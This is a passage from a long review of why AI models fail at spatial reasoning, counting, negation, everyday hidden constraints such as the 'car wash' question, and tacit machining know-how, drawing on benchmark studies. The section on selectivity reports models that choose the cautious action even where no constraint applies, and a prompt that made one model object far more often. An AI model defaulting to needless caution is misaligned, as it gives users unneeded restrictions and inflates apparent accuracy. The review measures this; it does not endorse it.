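|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smallest | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| CLIP, largest | 28.4 | 59.0 | 12.7 | 52.0 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
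| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

CLIP scored below chance on negation because it ignored the word "not". Given a photo of a red car, it would choose the caption "a photo of a car that is not red", since that caption mentions red. It did best relative to chance on counting, which is also the most common of the four skills tested in LAION's captions. This comparison slightly favors CLIP because the counting pictures came from LAION.

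Molmo learned from more captions with counts than LLaVA-1.5 did, and it counted much better. But its developers also trained it on the coordinates of objects in pictures, so the captions may not fully explain the difference.

### Would more of the same data help?

The researchers then compared 32 CLIP models of different sizes. The models were trained on datasets of 80 million, 400 million or two billion captioned images, for a total of three billion to 34 billion examples, counting repeats. Errors in ordinary object recognition fall steeply as such models grow, but errors on spatial relations and time did not fall at all. The error rate on negation fell very slightly, to about 87%. Counting improved, but the fitted curve suggests that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

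People who speak other languages might mention different things, so Kamath and colleagues also tested a CLIP model whose training data included foreign captions translated into English. It did worse than the English-only model of the same size on three of the tests. Its score on negation was higher, at 15.5% compared with 11.5%, but still below chance. They conclude that speakers of all languages omit these things, but they didn't count how often the foreign captions mentioned positions or numbers.

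The title's claim that scale can't overcome pragmatics is broader than this evidence. The scaling study covers one older family of models, all trained by matching pictures to web captions. Outside that family, the larger LLaVA-1.5 model scored 62% on spatial relations and the smaller one scored 38%. Qwen2-VL, with only seven billion parameters, reached 98%. Several closed models scored above 90% on two or three of the four tests. Their developers don't publish their training data, so these scores could reflect scale, data collected to teach these skills, or a different training method. Kamath and colleagues also acknowledge that their scaling curves might not hold at much larger scales.

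The evidence supports a narrower claim that training a larger CLIP on more web captions of the same kind is a poor way to teach it about position, negation or time.

### Asking people to write it down

If people leave out details because nobody needs them, they should include them when asked. Kamath and colleagues tested this by having online workers caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets of instructions came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth to ask for all four kinds of content. The table shows how many captions out of 100 contained each kind.

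| Instructions | Spatial relations | Counts | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (used for Molmo) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Researchers' own | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The large increases in negation and time are good evidence that annotators could already express these things. The missing content therefore belongs with facts too obvious to say, not with tacit knowledge. COCO's instructions are a slightly unfair baseline for time because they prohibited describing what might have happened in the past or future. But the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions produced no more captions about time than COCO's did.

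Asking annotators for one kind of content did little to elicit other kinds. They supplied the counts and positions that the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions requested. Requiring longer captions didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers added a 50-word minimum to COCO's instructions, half of the captions contained counts and a fifth contained spatial relations, but none contained negation or time.

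Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect enough captions to train a model from scratch, so they trained LLaVA-1.5 further on 26,000 examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, the same share as in the captions their instructions had produced. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary training data. The gain is small, and the experiment did not test the new captions themselves, because the counting examples came from an existing set of questions about pictures.

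Negation is also difficult because every picture lacks an endless number of things. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding* that mentioning a missing basketball would be correct but trivial. They therefore collected captions about absences that make a scene dangerous, such as an angle grinder without a guard. Training LLaVA-1.5 on 8,770 pictures with such captions raised its score from 9 to 53 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 5, the best commercial model they tested, scored 50. Some of LLaVA's gain probably came from learning what this dataset's captions usually mention.

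More examples of negation do not always help. *From No to Know* (2025), a review of research on negation, warns that models can learn superficial cues from the examples instead of what the negation means.

### When the words are there but the model ignores them

Missing words may not be the main obstacle for CLIP. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch and varied how many captions correctly stated where things were. They then tested whether the models could tell left from right in the household photos Kamath and colleagues had used. The models averaged 50.0%, the same as guessing, and did no better when every caption stated a relation. Making half of those statements false made no detectable difference.

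In ten existing models of this kind, the information was often present in the numbers that represent a picture. A simple probe could tell left from right in 77–99% of the household photos. But the models did not use that information when matching pictures to captions. In the newly trained models, the numbers for "left" and "right" captions were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.987 out of 1. People use the two words in nearly the same contexts, and CLIP's training rarely forces it to separate them. It can usually match a caption about a dog to the left of a sofa with the correct picture by finding the dog and the sofa.

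These models were small and were trained on 29 million examples, far fewer than the billions in the scaling study. Still, the experiment seriously challenges the idea that better captions would be enough for CLIP. A model that has to write "left" or "right" gets a direct penalty for choosing the wrong word, which may be one reason generative models do so much better on these photos.

Generative models, too, can ignore what a picture shows. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to fill the gap in sentences such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". In the accompanying picture, the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball, but a model may answer "volleyball" because the words suggest it. The researchers picked out the cases in which a model gave the same wrong answer with and without the picture. In those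 cases, the four models they compared could usually confirm that the right thing was in the picture (64–93% of the time), but they were much worse at rejecting the false alternative, such as women playing volleyball (16–30%). A model can therefore follow a habit it learned from text even when the picture supplies the fact.

### What late-2026 models can do

The newest models have largely closed the gap with people on simple spatial relations. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on spatial reasoning about flat images, compared with 95.8% for people. On *FlowBench* (2026), which includes questions about left and right and about which objects are closest, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and people 87.2%, although they answered different subsets of the questions.

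Size alone does not seem to explain the progress. According to *Sophon* (2026), a Qwen model with seven billion parameters scored 51.1% on another spatial test, and one with 32 billion scored only slightly higher, at 54.7%. Three leading models from other developers scored around 80%, and they probably differ from the Qwen models in training data and methods as well as size.

Counting remains harder. In Rasheed and colleagues' comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7% and people scored 94.0%. The model did better when it could use tools to mark each object before counting. In Su, Lin and colleagues' *HumanSightBench* (2026), it solved only 27.5% of the counting questions with three attempts at each. All the questions were easy for people, but the researchers had removed those that models already answered reliably, so this score understates how well models generally count.

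Negation has improved less clearly. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026) reports that models still tend to answer questions about pictures as if the word "not" were absent. On Jiang and colleagues' safety pictures, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o each found about 35% of the missing objects, and Claude Opus 4.8 found about 45%. GPT-4o had drafted the reference lists that people then checked, so it could evidently name many missing items when asked for them by category. Its low score may therefore reflect what it mentions more than what it can recognise. None of these results comes from repeating Kamath and colleagues' negation test on the newest models.

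Video seems especially promising for teaching models about time, because it shows what happens before and after an event without anyone having to describe it. Models still understand video less well than people do. The best of the six models in Rasheed and colleagues' comparison scored 75.6%, against 82.6% for people. In *CountVideoBench* (2026), people counted the objects in short clips exactly right 90.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the best models. Both saw the same ten frames, but people could replay them as often as they liked. These tests compare finished models, so they don't show how much training on video helped.

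### When models write the captions

Many developers now have models rewrite image captions before training on them. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) explains that web captions are short and seldom describe where things are, which makes them poor for teaching image generators to follow detailed requests. In *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025), model-written captions included about 20 times as many of the researchers' target concepts as the original captions did.

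A model that learned to describe pictures from people's captions may also have learned to leave out what people leave out. It can name every object on a table without saying how many there are or which one is missing. Kamath and colleagues found similar omissions in LLaVA-1.5's training text, much of which GPT-4 had written. GPT-4's instructions asked for counts and positions but not for negation or time, and the last two remained rare.

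Asking for more detail can also introduce errors. Words for numbers appeared in 12.4% of LLaVA-1.5's training text, but only 6.0% contained a real count that matched the picture. Many of the other number words were wrong counts, and GPT-4 also sometimes wrote "left of" instead of "right of". Training on such captions gives a model more spatial words and numbers, but some of them are wrong.

A better captioning model would make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-4. Its successors can probably describe left and right well enough to teach other models. They are less reliable for counts, and for negation someone still has to decide which absences are worth mentioning. The effect of model-written captions also depends on what the new model is for. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that training on such captions for Facebook and Instagram videos made a model better at finding the video that matched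 a description but worse at classifying videos. The team suspected repetitive phrasing and had another model rewrite the captions.

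## Why do models still fail at easy everyday problems?

Pictures and extra captions can supply a missing fact, but a model may also fail when it already has every fact it needs. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 as the frame problem. A program that plans actions needs some way to tell which unstated facts matter to the task. Jo treats the question about walking or driving to a car wash as a modern example.

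The best-known test of everyday physical knowledge is PIQA, which Yonatan Bisk, Rowan Zellers and colleagues published in 2020. Each question gives a goal and two ways to reach it. For example, to apply eyeshadow without a brush, should someone use a cotton swab or a toothpick? Bisk and colleagues expected such questions to be hard for models because reporting bias limits what people write about physical things. People got 95% right and the best model got about 77%, while guessing would give 50%. By 2024, the largest open models scored about 85% after pretraining alone. Developers now rarely report PIQA scores for leading chatbots. The questions have also been online for six years, so newer models may have been trained on them.

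PIQA also makes it easy for a model to tell which detail matters, because the two options usually differ in only one.

### The car wash question

The options in the car wash question contain no such hint, because walking and driving are both normal ways to travel 50 metres. Walking fails only because the car has to be at the car wash. This requirement is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that determines which action can work.

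Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, had each model choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 11 of the 53 correctly chose to drive. Each model then answered ten more times. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three versions of Gemini were right every time, another 15 models were right sometimes, and 33 were never right.

Some correct answers were based on reasons that had nothing to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the first attempt because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. Its next ten answers included the same argument but recommended walking.

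A polling company put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Only seven models did better, and GPT-5, with seven correct answers out of ten, did about as well. The other 28.5% of people presumably know where cars get washed, but they were choosing between two buttons and had little reason to think hard.

Wunderlich published the test on the website of Opper, which sells access to models and tools for giving them relevant context. The article recommends such context as a remedy, so Opper had an interest in the result, although it released the full data. In Opper's later poll, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models still chose walking.

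### How distance competes with the constraint

Li and colleagues studied why models say "walk" by varying the distance. They used seven models whose internal probabilities they could read, and calculated a score for each question:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. The experiment had three steps:

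1. Ask about a car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is always correct.
2. Ask about a coffee shop at the same distances. Walking makes sense when it is near and driving when it is far.
3. Compare how the two scores change with distance.

In all seven models, the car wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop score, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, although it was lower throughout. If the need for the car had determined the models' answers, the car wash score would have been negative at every distance.

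At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for the coffee shop and +4.9 for the car wash. The need for the car made "walk" less likely, but it was still about 130 times as probable as "drive". As the distance grew, the model first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so at 1 kilometre it still favoured walking to the car wash.

Six of the seven models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but its score also fell as the distance grew. It had only a weak preference for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away (+0.9), so the constraint had to shift its score only modestly to produce the right answer. The shift was smaller when the errand was replacing a flat tyre, and the model favoured walking at 10 and 50 metres.

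Li and colleagues read the probabilities before the model had written anything, so these scores describe the answer it would give immediately. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning first may give a different answer, though not always a better one. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-OSS-120B was right in only one of ten attempts.

In some other problems, the hidden constraint was strong enough to determine the answer. When the tempting option was a cheaper place that couldn't provide the service, five of six models chose correctly at every price. Models seem to weigh a hidden constraint against other considerations and sometimes give it too little weight.

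### Which constraints do models miss?

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote a wider set of everyday questions and tested 14 models. The table shows average accuracy on the 142 questions in which a hidden constraint applied.

| What the constraint concerns | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
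| Procedure: a step or opening time | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: what a service offers | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability: what a method can do | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: a condition for acting | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Models may score low on presence because the other questions more often name something that suggests a problem. Sofas are known to be heavy and a flat tyre is a known problem, but a car that needs washing can still move or stay where it is.

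Some of the gap between presence and the other kinds of constraint may come from the misleading cues in the questions. Presence questions always used a short distance or a quick method as the cue, and short distances were the most effective cue in the whole set. Questions about the other constraints also used weaker cues, such as a low price. In 19 problems that came in three versions, average accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest cue to 84% with the weakest.

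### When caution looks like understanding

The question about buying a gift card at the car wash identifies models that answer "drive" by default. Li and colleagues used this idea to build CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs in which a small edit removes the constraint and reverses the better choice. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp.

They measured selectivity, which is how much a model's choice depends on whether the constraint applies:

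S = p(A) − p(R)

p(A) is how often the model chooses the action that the constraint requires when the constraint applies. p(R) is how often it chooses the same action after the edit has removed the constraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets each version of the furniture question seven times. It treats the couch as too heavy to carry all seven times, and the lamp twice. Its selectivity is 7/7 − 2/7, or about 0.71. A model that treats every object as too heavy has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0. Both models get 100% on the couch question, which is the only one an ordinary test would include.

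Five human raters judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the better choice in both versions. The table shows results for five of the ten models the researchers tested in July 2026.

| | Follows the constraint when it applies | Follows it when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
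| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the questions where a constraint applied, but came fourth in selectivity. For 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually answered both versions with the action that the constraint would have required. It looked perfect in an ordinary test partly because it tended to choose the cautious option.

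GPT-5.4 missed the constraint in 8.4% of answers where it applied and followed it in 30.6% of answers where it didn't. Its accuracy was therefore 91.6% on questions where the constraint applied, but 80.5% over both versions. All ten models followed absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so an ordinary test, which includes only questions where the constraint applies, would overstate every model's accuracy.

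Selectivity counts both errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to have a car washed has to go home and get the car. A model that prefers the cautious option can therefore give good advice even when that preference is poor evidence of understanding. The human score is also somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the pairs.

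Models again missed constraints about presence most often, getting 73% right compared with 92–100% for the other kinds. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they said "drive" only 46% of the time on average. The models differed widely, though. Across the 16 presence pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never missed the constraint and DeepSeek V4 Pro rarely did, while GPT-5.4 missed it about half the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have learned from online discussion of the original question.

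### Impossible tasks among the numbers

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tests a harder kind of problem, in which no option works. In one example, a shopper has 320 amusement park tokens with a face value of 10 yuan each and wants to pay for 280 yuan of groceries with 28 of them. The supermarket takes 30 yuan off purchases over 200 yuan. The question is how much the shopper should pay and how much change they will get. The correct answer is that supermarkets don't accept amusement park tokens.

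The benchmark has 1,145 such questions, with an average of six numbers in each to prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, recognising the problem and declining to carry on in 54.8% of cases. Eight models did so less than 30% of the time. Models did worse on questions with more numbers, although those questions may also have been harder in other ways.

These percentages don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in normal use. The researchers had models rewrite each question until it read naturally and at least one of four strong models failed it, then kept up to five versions of each scenario. Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the four, so its own mistakes affected which questions were kept. The benchmark has no human scores for comparison.

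The scoring is also strict. Claude Opus 4.7 never mentioned the problem in 31.1% of its answers. In another 13.5%, it recognised the problem early but answered anyway, so a reader would at least have seen a warning.

### Instructions that help, and instructions that get in the way

Jo's instructions to describe the situation and the task helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 much more than extra facts did. With those instructions, the model scored 85% on the car wash question. When it was told that the user's Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, but not asked to describe the task, it was right in only 30% of trials.

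How the model described the task made a difference. Before all 17 correct answers that followed the instructions, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while before the three wrong ones it had written about getting the person there. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, "drive" is the natural continuation.

In a follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 trials. When Jo put the instructions inside the 60-line prompt of a product that coaches people through job interviews, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

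Jo argues that the longer prompt, which included instructions such as "Lead with specifics, not generalities", made the model answer before it reasoned. In a separate trial, the model began its reply with the wrong answer, "Short answer: Walk", and then correctly explained that the car had to be driven there.

That explanation is plausible but untested, because Jo didn't remove the instructions one at a time. The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words, and either could have caused the errors. Both of Jo's studies used a single question and models from one developer.

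An instruction can also raise accuracy by making a model more cautious about everything. To check for this, Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models, using both halves of each CORE-100 pair. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. A fourth instruction asked models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. It made DeepSeek R1 follow constraints that were absent 31 percentage points more often, and the model's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on questions where a constraint applied hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have detected the harm.

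An overall score can also hide a loss in accuracy on questions where the constraint applies. On Li and colleagues' wider question set, telling Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions before answering raised the share of questions it answered correctly in all ten attempts from 51% to 58%. But that share fell from 67% to 57% on the questions with a hidden constraint, which the instruction was meant to help with.

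These results are compatible with Jo's, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0% on the car wash question, while most of the models in Li and colleagues' experiment already got nearly all the constraint questions right and had little room to improve. But Jo didn't ask about a gift card, so the instructions may have made the model say "drive" more often whatever the errand.

### What the newest models get wrong

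The models in these studies date from July 2026 or earlier. The most informative test of the current generation is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for which researchers at Google wrote simple problems in 20 areas. In one problem, the solver counts the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Four people tried each original problem, and the researchers kept it only if at least three solved it. Each of the 136 originals has three variants with changed names, layouts or details, for a total of 544 problems.

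At least one older model also had to fail each problem, so the test is designed to expose weaknesses rather than to represent normal questions. Most of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the researchers had finished collecting problems.

The researchers report how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four versions of a problem correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

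| Model | Single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original problems correctly, so the best models now make fewer mistakes on a single try than one person does. Nobody measured how consistent people are over 16 attempts.

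Some drop between the two columns is inevitable, since small error rates add up over many attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random and it had a 97.8% chance of success each time, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors are concentrated in a few problems. Giving it four attempts at a problem instead of one raised its chance of at least one correct answer only from 97.8% to 97.9%, which means it fails about 2% of the problems almost every time.

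Kelly and colleagues conclude that a lack of ability rarely explains leading models' failures, since these models nearly always solved at least one version of each problem. That standard is generous, because a model that correctly counts the objects in one picture may be unable to count them in another where they overlap. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from problems that a model got wrong in all six recorded attempts.

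About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction (31%) or miscounting (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors, and Gemini 4 Carbon attributed nearly the same share to misread pictures. Pictures appear in 58% of the problems, so they cause somewhat more than their share of the errors.

More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistent score on mathematical and rule-following problems from 55% to 98%, but raised its score on vision problems only from 67% to 70%. If a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, reasoning carefully from the wrong number won't help.

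The exam provides much less evidence about hidden constraints, since only four of its 136 groups of problems test common sense and physical reasoning. The category of error closest to the car wash failure accounts for 8% of wrong answers. In these cases, the model overlooks the question's actual wording and solves a familiar version of the puzzle or accepts a false premise. The newest models clearly make few mistakes on simple written problems, but these studies don't show how well they distinguish problems where a constraint applies from those where it doesn't.

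### Do models lack the knowledge or fail to use it?

For problems like the car wash, the evidence strongly suggests that models have the knowledge they need but don't use it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "walk" to a prompt without the instructions to describe the task, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model then corrected itself in 95–100% of cases. Jo strongly hinted at the answer but didn't tell the model that the car has to be at the car wash.

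The results on impossible tasks are similar, though one of the experiments is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers returned to cases in which four models had recognised the problem and answered anyway. They removed the surrounding story and numbers and asked whether the impossible thing, such as paying a supermarket with amusement park tokens, could be done. The models said it couldn't in 90–97% of cases. This shows that they could state the relevant fact, but they had already shown that by recognising the problem the first time. The experiment leaves out the answers in which a model never mentioned the problem, where missing knowledge would be most likely.

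A different experiment in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* covers those answers. The researchers told two models to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions would allow the task. They didn't tell the models what was wrong with any particular question. The table shows the effect of the instruction.

| | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the trap, no instruction | 25.9% | 13.4% |
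| Avoided the trap, with instruction | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Never mentioned the problem, no instruction | 27.1% | 43.0% |
| Never mentioned the problem, with instruction | 0.4% | 5.0% |

The models could explain what was wrong with many tasks, which required already knowing the relevant facts, so missing knowledge can account for only a small part of their original failure to point out the problems. However, the experiment included no similar tasks that were possible, a gap that Li and colleagues warn about, so nobody knows how often the same instruction would make a model object to a sensible plan.

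Errors with pictures have a different cause. A model that counts five mugs when there are four has misread the picture. It doesn't lack general knowledge about mugs or fail to use a fact it has, so neither more facts nor a reminder to check the task is likely to fix the error.

Reporting bias may still contribute to the car wash failure, even if models have the necessary knowledge. People often write that a short distance is easy to walk, but they seldom write that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. A model trained on such text could learn both facts but rely much more on the first. Li and colleagues' distance experiment fits this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation by comparing models' errors with how often each fact appears in their training text.

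The finding that models mostly have the knowledge also depends partly on which questions researchers choose. An easy everyday problem has to depend on facts that nearly everyone knows, and such facts leave many traces in text even when few people state them. Failures on facts that only a few specialists know could have a different cause.

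## Can a model learn skills that experts never write down?

Text contains far less evidence of how a machinist cuts a thin brass rod than of everyday facts such as where cars get washed. Machinists learn such techniques mostly from each other, and they may be unable to explain some of what they do.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among a million others, for example, but usually can't say how they do it.

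The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational: things people could describe if they made the effort, but haven't.
- Somatic: things the body can do that people can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective: knowledge that belongs to a society and that people absorb by living in it, such as the rules of a language.

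Relational knowledge is the same as undocumented knowledge. The other two kinds are tacit in the stricter sense that they are hard to put into words.

The three kinds of tacit knowledge can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, recalls studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. Much of the knowledge they needed was only relational, but they still had to get it from people who already had it. An expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear.

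Most skills also combine all three kinds. In another of Collins's examples, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but somebody has to judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. That judgment depends on what people in a given society expect of bread.

### Which kinds can text carry?

Text can carry relational knowledge as soon as someone writes it down. Collins thinks somatic knowledge could also be explained in principle. An equation for balancing a bicycle could help an engineer build a machine that can ride one, even though it wouldn't teach a person to ride. He makes an exception for collective knowledge, which he sees no way to spell out "as far as we can foresee".

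A language model can learn a skill from examples without an explanation. Nobody has written down every rule of English, but models follow the rules fluently because every ordinary sentence is an example of the rules in use. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats this as clear evidence that some tacit knowledge has entered AI systems, but leaves open whether models can acquire all of it. Collective knowledge about language may therefore be the easiest kind for a model to learn, although it is the hardest to explain. A craft is harder to learn this way because people practise it on materials such as metal or dough, not in sentences.

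Some collective knowledge is also shared only in conversation for years before anyone publishes it. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe how gravitational-wave specialists responded to a physics professor's critique of their methods. The critique looked professional, but the specialists decided not to study it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and they recognised a familiar type of attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to each other in closed groups, which models can't join.

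The example is only partly convincing, because the physicists could put most of their reasons into words. A model with web search could check an author's record or notice that a journal's authors mainly cite each other. It would have more trouble finding out that specialists no longer take an idea seriously, since few of them would bother to publish a rebuttal.

### A slender brass part

In April 2025, Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who has also machined prototype parts for rocket engines, tested models on machining. For *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, he showed them a small brass part and asked for a detailed plan to make it. They could use a lathe, which spins the metal against a cutting tool, and a mill, which spins the tool instead. Most machinists in a small workshop would consider the job routine, but all the models made serious mistakes, which fall into three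 groups.

| Kind of error | What a plan did | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Left out flat faces and holes, or added a hole along the part's length | The plan describes a different part |
| Spatial reasoning | Clamped the end that needed a hole | The clamp is in the way of the drill |
| Missing know-how | Steadied the thin part by pressing on its end | The pressure makes the part bow |

Karvonen groups the last two as errors of physical reasoning, but they probably have different causes. Anyone who pictures the clamp can see that it is in the way, whereas someone who has never worked with thin brass might not expect the metal to bow.

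Most of the models, including Claude 3.7, GPT-4.5 and o1-pro, failed at the first step because they never described the part reasonably. Their plans therefore provide little evidence about their other abilities. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features, in about one attempt in four, so almost all the evidence about physical reasoning comes from that model.

Gemini's spatial error involved a hole through the side of the part near one end. Its usual plan was to grip that end in a collet block, a holder that fits into the mill's vise, and machine the features at the other end. It would then turn the block 90 degrees and drill the hole. But the part turns with the block, so the block still covers the spot where the hole should go.

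### When the textbook remedy bends the part

The part's shape was the main practical difficulty. A long, thin rod bends away from the cutting tool or vibrates against it, a vibration machinists call chatter. A common rule of thumb is to take care when the length is more than three times the diameter. Here it was more than ten times, and Gemini didn't mention the problem.

When Karvonen asked about chatter, Gemini suggested a tailstock, a support that presses against the free end of the rod. This is the standard advice for long parts, but the finished part is soft brass and only 3/16 of an inch (about 5 mm) across, so the pressure can bend it.

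A machinist might instead start with a bar 3/4 of an inch across and cut it to its final diameter in a single deep pass. Textbooks usually recommend several light passes. The formula for how far a round bar bends shows why the unusual method works:

δ ∝ F × L³ / d⁴

Here δ is how far the bar bends, F is the sideways force from the tool, L is the distance from the clamp to the tool and d is the bar's diameter. With light passes, the whole bar gets thinner each time, so the tool ends up pushing on a long, thin rod. With one deep pass that starts at the free end, the metal between the tool and the clamp is still at full thickness. It is four times as thick as the finished part, so the same force bends it 4⁴ = 256 times less. A deep cut increases the force by less than 256 times, so the bar still bends less than it would with light passes.

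Karvonen learned this method from mentors and calls such knowledge tacit. In Collins's terms, though, it is mostly relational, because Karvonen explained it in a short paragraph. A model could also have worked it out from the bending formula in engineering textbooks, so Gemini's failure doesn't show that the method can't be learned from text. Other parts of the job are harder to write down. Karvonen expects that even a good plan would need some trial and error at the machine, and a machinist can feel a step of a thousandth of an inch with a fingertip.

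Machinists don't write such methods down, mainly because showing an apprentice is quicker. Karvonen contrasts this with programming and law, where the work itself produces detailed text, such as code and contracts. A finished brass part doesn't show how the machinist held it. Karvonen has since tried the same part on newer models, including Claude Fable 5, and has seen some improvement in vision but little or none in spatial reasoning. A preview of DeepSeek V4, for example, identified the hole in the side but proposed standing the part upright to drill it, which would put the hole in the end.

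### A test with a marking scheme

A second engineer found more encouraging results with simpler parts. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* (2026), Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the company Amodo, gave models engineering drawings of two parts to make on a lathe. The models had to list the operations in a fixed format, and a program marked each plan against 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks on things like the order of operations, the choice of tool, and where each cut starts and ends.

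A plan usually has to pass every check to produce a good part, because one mistake spoils the steps that follow. If a model passes each of 40 checks 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will produce a perfect plan only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). Some errors are harmless, such as choosing a clamp that takes longer to set up, but Andy found that most plans that scored below 100% contained at least one serious error.

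The models could sometimes plan the first part. None produced a fully working plan for the second, more complex part, and they often failed to give an answer that the program could mark.

The models did well on several practical points. They mostly put operations in the right order, and they removed the tailstock before cutting the finished part off the bar. When Andy offered a bar that was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm for holding it and cutting it off, every model rejected it every time.

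The models were worse at preparing for later steps. When a machinist turns the outside of a part, the cut should continue at least 2 mm past the end to leave room for cutting the part off cleanly. Most models left out this extra length more than half the time, although Gemini usually included it. Models also sometimes left out a step they had used correctly elsewhere, such as adding a tailstock, which missing knowledge can't easily explain. Asking them to review their own plans didn't raise their scores, even with 20 lines of hints about common errors.

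A tailstock is the right answer in this test but the wrong one in Karvonen's. Even if a model has read many recommendations to use a tailstock, it still needs to recognise when using one on a particular part would do harm.

Both tests are small. A single engineer ran each one, and together they cover three parts. Karvonen judged the plans personally, and Andy wrote the marking scheme. Neither engineer compared the models with human machinists or cut any metal to check whether the plans worked.

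### What models can do in late 2026

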